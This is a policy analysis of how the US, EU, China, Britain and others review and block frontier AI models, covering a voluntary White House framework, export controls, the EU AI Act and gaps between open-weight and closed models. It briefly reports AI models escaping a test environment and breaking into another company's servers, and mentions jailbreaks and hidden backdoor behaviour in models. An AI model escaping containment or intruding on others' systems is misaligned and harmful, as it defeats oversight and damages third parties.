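Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Late testing gives more useful results because a test of an early version may miss abilities that later training adds. But a developer that learns of a problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it.

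The framework was still vague in September. One source told Axios that officials defined a covered model only by telling companies that they would know one when they were making it. Participants were also still asking how to approach the government and who would look at their models. The framework contained no procedure for reporting incidents to the public, even though in July, during internal pre-release testing, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

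Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over government power, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Later that month it agreed with the government to narrow its request, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

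The government is withholding the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, and warns in its letter of "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. Someone may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have been speaking loosely. A judge could examine the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

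Protect Democracy had asked for documents that identify the framework's legal basis. The government pointed to one record, a draft executive order from 24 May that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers, and withheld that too. So the public does not know which statute, if any, the administration thinks it is acting under.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

The review does not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios's sources added that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. The exemption may be temporary, since the Yicai article cites two people who attended the August meeting as saying that officials ruled out testing open-weight models "for now".

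Exempting open-weight models from review looks backwards on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a pre-release review is the last chance to stop such a model from spreading. The best defence of the exemption is that open models have been less capable. Kimi K3, for example, did far worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests, and a review aimed at the most dangerous hacking abilities could reasonably start with the models that have them. But a capability threshold would also exempt the weaker open models, and unlike a blanket exemption, it would stop exempting them once they caught up.

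The exemption changes little for Chinese models because the review is voluntary. According to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", which Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. The administration has also considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another option was the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to deal with.

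Critics are more worried about competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that not reviewing open models could help Chinese companies, because an American company with a closed model may have to wait for officials while a Chinese rival publishes its weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, read the choice as a sign that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese models. American open-weight developers also avoid the delay, so it puts closed models at a disadvantage, not American models in general.

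### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that the government's steps together amount to licensing, while conceding that no single step does. The government restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited launch that it did not want, and it opened GPT-5.6 to everyone only after the reported green light. On this account, companies volunteer because the Anthropic order remains a threat to any that don't.

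Conner's larger worry is that an administration could abuse the framework because it has no public rules. In theory, it could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody would find out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare in October, raises further questions about the framework, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner does not reject all intervention, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

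Others see similar pressure on companies. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that this is a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. A legal commentary on Mondaq said taking part might prove nearly mandatory because refusing could bring scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

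The White House formally rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance in the section 3 disclaimer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the administration has also stressed that the framework is voluntary. On this view, officials advise developers, who decide when to launch.

Conner calls the Anthropic order a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. This overstates the conflict with the text, since the disclaimer never covered export controls, but it describes the incentives much better. A licensing law would make it illegal for a company to launch without permission. No known rule prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the company had just watched the Commerce Department remove a competitor's best models from the market within hours. At the July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export control chief, drew the same connection between the voluntary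 review and his bureau's powers.

In some ways the arrangement is worse for developers than licensing. A licensing system would normally tell them what to submit and how long to wait, and give them a written decision they could appeal. Approval over the phone gives them nothing to hold the government to, and Commerce could restrict the model the next day. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because a company that agrees to one has no decision to take to court. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without a statute behind it. If that is right, as it probably is, officials have a reason to keep making requests instead of issuing orders.

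The claim of de facto licensing fits only a few companies with very capable closed models. Open-weight developers are exempt, and Axios's sources expected the review to leave out many companies with weaker systems. Most of the public evidence also concerns a single launch. The emails to companies show that officials were still clearing early customers in September, but not that they delayed another public release. A better test would be a company that declined a request and launched anyway. If nothing happened to it, the White House's description would look accurate. The evidence from June and July, though, suggests that government permission mattered in practice to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the order's disclaimer gave them little protection.

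### What Congress could put in its place

Congress could settle the legal basis by passing a statute. Several proposals exist, but most deal more with what developers must do than with when the government may block a model.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cover models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. De Mooy describes it as requiring transparency, independent audits and security tests. Developers can calculate whether a model meets the bill's threshold before training begins, but they can't do this with the order's classified threshold. However, computing power is a crude measure of danger, since further training after the main run can add new abilities with little extra computing power. De Mooy suggests publishing a simple screen so developers can find out whether they face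 review, while keeping the detailed tests secret. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with published key lengths and classified assessment methods.

Other bills are narrower. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. Conner also describes the FRONTIER Act, which has bipartisan support in the House, and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems.

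OpenAI published a blueprint the day after Trump signed the order. It would strengthen CAISI as the main federal evaluator and write several state laws into federal law before overriding state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic has called for mandatory testing and for giving the government power to block high-risk models.

A confidential draft bill by Anthropic would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* in The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic would be among the first companies to benefit from such a high bar for blocking models. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic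 said that this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

The proposals that do deal with blocking or delaying a model differ in who decides, on what proof and with what appeal:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they must show | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and officials clear early partners | A score above a classified threshold | The order provides no appeal |
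| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | In court, before any block |
| Center for American Progress | The executive branch, for a limited time | Requirements that Congress would set, with mandatory disclosure | In court, possibly with an override by Congress |
| De Mooy | The reviewing agencies, with release by default when time runs out | Written reasons tied to published standards | An appeal to another government authority |

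The June order shows how much the standard of proof matters. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak Amazon reported made a catastrophe imminent. Anthropic would have replied that much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration. The government might well have lost, unless it had secret evidence to show the judge. Supporters of the draft could call that the right result for a weak case, but a model can be dangerous for weeks before anyone misuses it, and during that time a court might find the risk serious but not imminent.

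The think tank's proposal would let officials act first and justify themselves afterwards, which suits an emergency better. But a temporary block can do most of its damage before a judge hears the case. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order, for example, ended without a ruling because Commerce lifted the controls first. A statute based on the proposal would therefore need to require a first hearing within days and end the block if the government misses that deadline.

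## How do the European Union, China and others block AI systems?

The European Union already has a law that sets out when officials may take an advanced model off the market and how developers can object. Congress is still drafting such a law. China runs two systems, one for AI services offered to its own public and one for technology leaving the country. Britain tests models in depth but has no dedicated AI law. Other governments have dealt with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, under privacy law or the rules for office computers. Officials in all these places talk about security, but their concerns often differ.

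### The European Union can withdraw a model after release

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for model developers apply to those who make "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American rule of January 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models. The act defines systemic risk broadly, to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that was very good at manipulating voters could therefore qualify even if it could not hack anything, whereas the American review covers only hacking.

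The European Commission explains in an answer about its enforcement powers that developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. Developers do not need permission to launch. The Commission's AI Office can start asking questions before a release, but the act sets no waiting period like the 30 days in the American order.

Under *Article 91* of the amended act, the AI Office can begin by asking a developer for documents. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before any evaluation, it must consult a board of member states. The Commission can then request access through the model's programming interface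 or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Its request must give reasons, a legal basis and a deadline.

*Article 93* gives the Commission the power to block a model. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The drafting is slightly odd because the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests measures to reduce a risk, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is much harsher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to a breach or a serious systemic risk. That is the sensible reading, and a court would probably expect more evidence for withdrawing a model than for changing its safeguards.

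Under the *Article 101* page, a developer that fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A rich company could in theory pay the fine and keep its model on sale, but the article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make that expensive.

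### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the obligations for "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement did not extend to the most advanced models. The European Commission's powers to evaluate these models, request their withdrawal and fine their developers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it will still prefer "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers where these fall short.

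The amendments may also have given the Commission a firmer way to block a chatbot. The act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5.6, from an AI system built on it, such as ChatGPT. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. Over these systems the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which can order products withdrawn from sale, whereas Article 93, which covers models, mentions only requests. The Commission might therefore be able to remove a chatbot more quickly by acting against the app rather than the model.

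The same amendments prohibit systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly do it because their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. An image generator with no hacking ability could be barred from the European market for reasons of dignity and child protection, which have little to do with national security.

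A developer in Europe has much better procedural protection than Anthropic had in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and *Recital 169*, an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the act. *Article 94* also gives model developers the procedural rights that EU product law gives other manufacturers. Under that law, a company has at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure unless the matter is urgent, whereas Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes.

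### National security stays with the member states

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The act would still cover a chatbot that a company sells to both an army and the public.

The Commission's power is therefore closer to product safety regulation than to a national security veto. Any such veto belongs to each of the 27 member governments separately. If French ministers thought a foreign model endangered French military networks, they would have to act under French law, and the AI Act would neither help nor stop them. The German government could assess the same model and decide not to act.

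But governments cannot stretch the exclusion without limit. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal site, describes how member states have long tried to keep sole control of national security, and how the Court of Justice has responded by imposing conditions. In surveillance cases, the court has held that a government does not escape EU law just by citing national security. A government could easily defend banning a model from army computers on this ground, but would find it much harder to defend a ban for everyone if the model was lawful under the AI Act. The court has not yet decided a case like that.

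### China screens chatbots for political content

In China, a company needs clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies brought the Interim Measures for generative AI services into force in August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. They do not cover models that companies use only internally or for research.

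The measures tell companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or damages national unity, as well as discriminatory, violent or obscene content. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into a numerical test. A company must assemble at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another 500 questions that it should answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

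Western safety testers also check whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing too many harmless ones. But the Chinese list of dangers mostly concerns the content of answers, so a model that is excellent at hacking could still pass.

The same rules keep most foreign models out. If a foreign service breaks them, the CAC can tell other agencies to block it. The 2024 standard also required companies building on somebody else's model to choose one registered with the authorities, so a Shanghai start-up could not base a public chatbot on an unregistered American model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also refused to serve customers in China, so lifting the Chinese block alone would not bring their models in.

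A company can challenge an administrative decision in China by asking a higher authority to reconsider it or by suing. But a developer that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has a reason not to sue the agency over the current one.

### China also wants to control exports of AI technology

Until October 2026, China had few AI-specific export rules for Chinese companies that wanted to publish a model's weights abroad. It did have a general list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Since 2020 the list has covered the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. The July 2025 version added battery technology, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*.

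On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), invited comments until 15 November but required exporters to register immediately, before the list was final. An exporter must register if it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Exporters must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price on the form.

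*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV for the thresholds at which the draft covers large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability. The ranking test could catch a small, efficient model that the other two would miss. Because rankings change, a model could also drop out of the top ten a few months after its release. The account did not explain who would rank the models.

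The draft would also ban the export of models trained on "core data", which China's data law defines as information that bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. It would restrict models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. A small medical model could therefore need a licence because of the records used to train it, even if it could do nothing dangerous.

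AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry is concerned about systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Similar abilities led Washington to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Chinese government is therefore concerned with political content when it screens chatbots for domestic users, and mostly with hacking and sensitive data when it controls exports.

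In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), ifeng's full text of the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers, a spokesperson explains that the controls apply when restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface does not. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers. Under the Chinese approach, a developer in Toronto could have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic would have needed a licence to install the model in a Canadian customer's data centre.

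Publishing weights counts as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic licence that lets companies release a model almost as soon as they report it. The controls do not cover models already published, such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the proposed size limit, so a successor of the same size would have to go through the new procedure.

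It is hard to know how automatic the registration will be in practice. The CCTV-affiliated account, as Stan quotes it, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Filing a form does not usually give a company rights, so the wording suggests that officials see registration as a form of permission, though a social media post is weak evidence of how a ministry interprets its own rule. Even if every application succeeds today, officials can use the procedure to see which models are about to leave the country, and they could refuse an application later.

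The October draft is milder than an idea officials had discussed a few months earlier. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The draft does not restrict access for ordinary foreign customers. An exporter can ask for reconsideration of a licensing decision or challenge it in court, as with other technology exports.

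### Four governments and one Chinese chatbot

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its app became popular worldwide within days. Governments that wanted to restrict it had no power designed for the purpose, so they used what they had:

- **Italy** used data protection law. Its data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority called the answer insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.
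- **Taiwan** acted on information security. On 31 January its digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because the service was a Chinese product that sent data across the border and might leak it.
- **Australia** banned DeepSeek from federal government devices on 4 February. The head of the home affairs department found an "unacceptable level of security risk", relying on advice from intelligence agencies that the government did not publish.
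- **South Korea** also acted on privacy. Its regulator recommended a pause, and new downloads stopped on 15 February. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, including the text of their prompts to a firm linked to ByteDance. Downloads resumed on 28 April after the company changed its practices.

None of these decisions depended on a test of what the model could help an attacker do. The Italian and South Korean regulators objected to how the company handled data, which it could change, and in South Korea it did. Taiwan objected partly to the country of origin, which a software update cannot change. Australia's ban covered only government systems, so users could keep the app on their own phones.

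The measures also placed almost no restrictions on the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so an Italian university could run the model on its own computers without sending any data to China, and the Italian order would not have applied. That result is fine for a regulator worried about personal data, but it would be a poor one for a regulator worried about hacking, because the downloaded model is just as capable as the one in the app.

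In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau published an inspection of five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, and warned that they repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan's status. The bureau and the CAC thus both treated chatbot answers about Taiwan as a security matter, but they held opposite views on which answers were dangerous.

### American companies and Chinese weights

In the United States, concern has shifted from the app to model weights. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are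 easy to adapt. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative.

A company can run a Chinese model on American servers without sending any data to China, in which case the objections from Rome and Seoul would not apply. The remaining risks are harder to measure. A developer could have trained hidden behaviour into the model, such as writing subtly insecure code in certain circumstances, and testers have no reliable way to rule this out. American companies could also come to depend on models whose next versions Beijing may withhold, and the October export rules make this worry more concrete. Neither risk proves that any particular model is unsafe. Both support a ban in a power station more strongly than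 a ban in a delivery app, and the chairs' recommendations roughly follow this distinction.

The report itself blocks nothing. Committee chairs can only recommend, and either Congress or the administration would have to turn their proposals into rules.

### Britain tests but has no AI law

British officials know more about the dangerous abilities of frontier models than most foreign governments do, because UK AISI tests the models. But developers give UK AISI access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a launch.

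To block a model, British ministers would have to use a law written for another purpose. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block deals that give somebody control of a sensitive company or technology. They first blocked a deal under it in July 2022, when the business secretary stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The Act might also let them stop a British laboratory from licensing its weights to a foreign buyer. It would not apply to an American company offering a chatbot to British subscribers, because the subscribers do not acquire the technology.

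Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to cut off an online service that seriously breaches the Online Safety Act, including a chatbot if the act covers it. But the act deals with illegal content and the protection of children, so Britain can more easily block a chatbot for showing harmful material to teenagers than for the hacking skills it might teach.

Labour promised in 2024 to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but no dedicated law has followed. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under the present arrangement, developers may share more with UK AISI because its testers cannot punish them. But developers can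 also stop sharing, and the government would have no AI law requiring them to continue.

### One model under five systems

Kimi K3, for example, is exempt from the American review because its weights are open. The EU does not exempt open models with systemic risk, so if K3's training exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as its size suggests, Moonshot has duties in Europe and the Commission could request that it withdraw the model. A withdrawal would not affect copies people had already downloaded. In China, the CAC would review the answers of a public chatbot based on K3, but the export rules would not restrict the published weights. British testers have measured K3's hacking ability, but ministers have no dedicated power to act on the result. An Australian official could ban K3 from government computers without testing it, as the DeepSeek ban showed.

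A developer could satisfy one of these governments without learning much about how the next would decide, because they check different things. The Chinese test covers content, an American test might cover hacking, and Italian regulators might ask where the company stores its data.

| System | Who decides | Test | Stage | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and officials clear early users | Hacking ability, against a classified threshold | Before release | The order provides no appeal |
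| US export control, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Risk that foreign military intelligence will get the technology | After release, in the case of Fable 5 | In court, but no judge has ruled on such an order |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the act or systemic risk, including risks to rights and public health | Mostly after release | A hearing, then the Court of Justice |
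| China, public chatbots | Cyberspace Administration | Mainly political and other forbidden content | Before public launch | Reconsideration or a lawsuit |
| China, technology exports (draft) | Commerce and science ministries | Size, capability, training data and sensitive uses | Before the technology leaves China | Reconsideration or a lawsuit |
| Britain | Ministers, or a court at Ofcom's request, under general laws | National security in a deal, or illegal and harmful content online | Depends on the law used | Judicial review or an appeal |
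| DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea | Data protection authorities | Handling of personal data | After release | Changing its practices, or going to court |
| DeepSeek in Taiwan and Australia | Government departments | Risk to official information | After release, mainly on government systems | No dedicated appeal |

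## Why might a government want the last word on its own?

Outside the EU, none of these governments shares the decision to block an AI system with another country. This is partly habit, but a national veto also has advantages over a shared decision, which are clearest in an emergency. Suppose officials learn on a Friday afternoon that hackers have found a way past the safeguards on a hosted model and are using it to attack hospitals.

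### Acting within hours

A government acting alone can call the developer and have the model offline by evening, much as happened with the two Anthropic models on 12 June. If ten governments had to decide together, they would need to find the right officials in ten capitals, agree on what the evidence shows and then agree on a remedy, all within a weekend.

This is a good reason to let one government act first, but a weaker reason to let it keep a restriction in place alone, because after a few days there is time to show the evidence to others. Most of the June block's 18 days fell well after the emergency stage. A developer can also withdraw its own model faster than any government can order it to, so the government's power matters most when the developer disagrees about the danger.

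Shared decisions are even less appealing if every member must agree. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus, and Russia is a member. If a body like that had to approve every block, Russia could keep a dangerous model on sale by refusing to agree. Governments could instead let any member suspend a model for a week and require a majority to extend the suspension. They could also share only their test methods, which requires no vote in a crisis. Hurel concedes in the RUSI commentary that standards bodies often move more slowly than governments do in a security scare, and suggests starting with a few basics, such as published criteria for what triggers a review.

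### Secret evidence and angry voters

Officials may know about the hospital attacks only because their spies are reading the hackers' messages. If the officials show the messages to a dozen governments, the hackers may find out and change how they communicate.

But governments do share such material in small groups. The "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have exchanged intelligence for decades. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 their leaders jointly warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Secrecy is therefore a poor argument against consulting four close allies, though it is a good one against consulting a large forum.

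Secrecy also protects bad decisions. Outsiders still can't tell whether officials had good evidence in June that a Chinese-linked group was using the jailbreak. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht expects this problem to reinforce itself, because once agencies classify the important information, they can keep arguing that only they know enough to decide. A judge with access to classified material could review the evidence without making it public.

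A government also has to answer to its voters, who will blame it if the hospital attacks succeed. They can remove it at the next election, but they can't remove a committee of foreign officials or a company's board. Leicht points out that developers' assurances are usually "probabilistic and time-limited", such as that there probably won't be many jailbreaks, or that copying the model would take a while. Those assurances are of little use to an official who will be blamed for a disaster.

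However, voters can only judge decisions they know about, and the White House has not published its framework for reviewing models. Accountability is also a much better argument for blocking a system at home than for switching it off abroad, because a Canadian developer who loses access under an American order cannot vote against the president who approved it.

### Who can switch a model off

The state where a developer is based can shut off a hosted model everywhere, because it can fine the company and prosecute its executives. It doesn't need to reach servers in other countries, since the company controls them.

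Any state other than the United States can block the model only at home. If France banned Fable 5, Anthropic would have to stop serving French customers but could still serve German ones. A determined user in Lyon might get round the ban by connecting through a foreign server. More importantly, the ban would not stop a hacker in another country from using the model against a French hospital. A French veto therefore offers French people little protection against dangers that cross borders, and they depend on what Washington decides. This gives other governments a reason to want a say in the American decision, even if they have vetoes of their own.

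A large market can still put pressure on a foreign developer. The EU can impose heavy fines, and a company might respond by changing its model for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions. But that is the company's choice, and the EU cannot order it to withdraw the model from Brazil.

The United States also has leverage over computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A foreign developer that rents American servers could therefore lose access to them if the US government ordered it.

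### Fewer users, fewer leaks

Governments also worry that wider access will let a model's abilities leak. Thieves might steal the weights from a poorly guarded data centre, a rival might train its own model on the model's answers, or a customer might find a jailbreak. Each extra user or server adds a little risk, and these risks add up. Anthropic had listed about 160 organisations for early access to Mythos. If, for illustration, each had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one breach within a year would be about 55 per cent.

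This supports a short list of users, which could still include foreigners. A careless American company is as useful to a thief as a careless foreign one. Nationality is an especially awkward test for AI laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these engineers. That conclusion goes too far, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the June order did not cover. Still, the order shut out some of Anthropic's own staff.

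A short list also excludes people who would use the model for defence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic is reporting on its own programme, but the point does not depend on the exact number. American and Korean companies use much of the same software, so a Korean engineer may find a flaw that Americans need to fix.

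### How soon a substitute arrives

Blocking a hosted model works only until people can get something equally good elsewhere. Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to block, and several groups have measured how far the best ones lag behind the best hosted models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

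The gap in hacking ability looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

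These estimates cover different models, dates and tests, so they don't show that hacking skills always spread more slowly than other abilities. CAISI found the opposite when it tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The model matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from the previous December overall, which implies gaps of about four and six months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Laboratories may also have had stronger models in private before releasing them, as Raschka notes, so the gap between what each side can build may be longer.

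The June block allows a more direct comparison. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later. So even if the United States had never lifted its block, within five months anyone with enough computing power could have run a model with similar hacking ability on these tests.

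Ordinary customers could switch much sooner. GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, and Axios reported that it could carry out tasks independently as well as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model Fable 5 fell back on. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A software company that lost Fable 5 on 12 June could find a decent replacement within a week or so, while an attacker who wanted the abilities of Mythos 5 had to wait until autumn. Supporters of a veto can fairly say that it held back the dangerous ability for longest, but the commercial damage starts almost immediately.

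### What a few months can buy

UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. In three to seven months, software companies can find and repair many flaws, provided they can use the stronger model while attackers cannot. A complete block wastes this time, as it did from 12 to 26 June, when even the organisations chosen to look for flaws with Mythos 5 could not use it. The partial reopening on 26 June made much better use of the delay.

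Repairs also have to reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. A three-month delay is therefore useful for a browser that updates itself within weeks, but does little for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years.

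A delay of this length also can't keep an ability out of hostile hands permanently, and it may be too short for some other dangers. Better defences against engineered diseases, for example, could take years to build. UK AISI measured only hacking, so its figures don't show how long a lead in biology would last.

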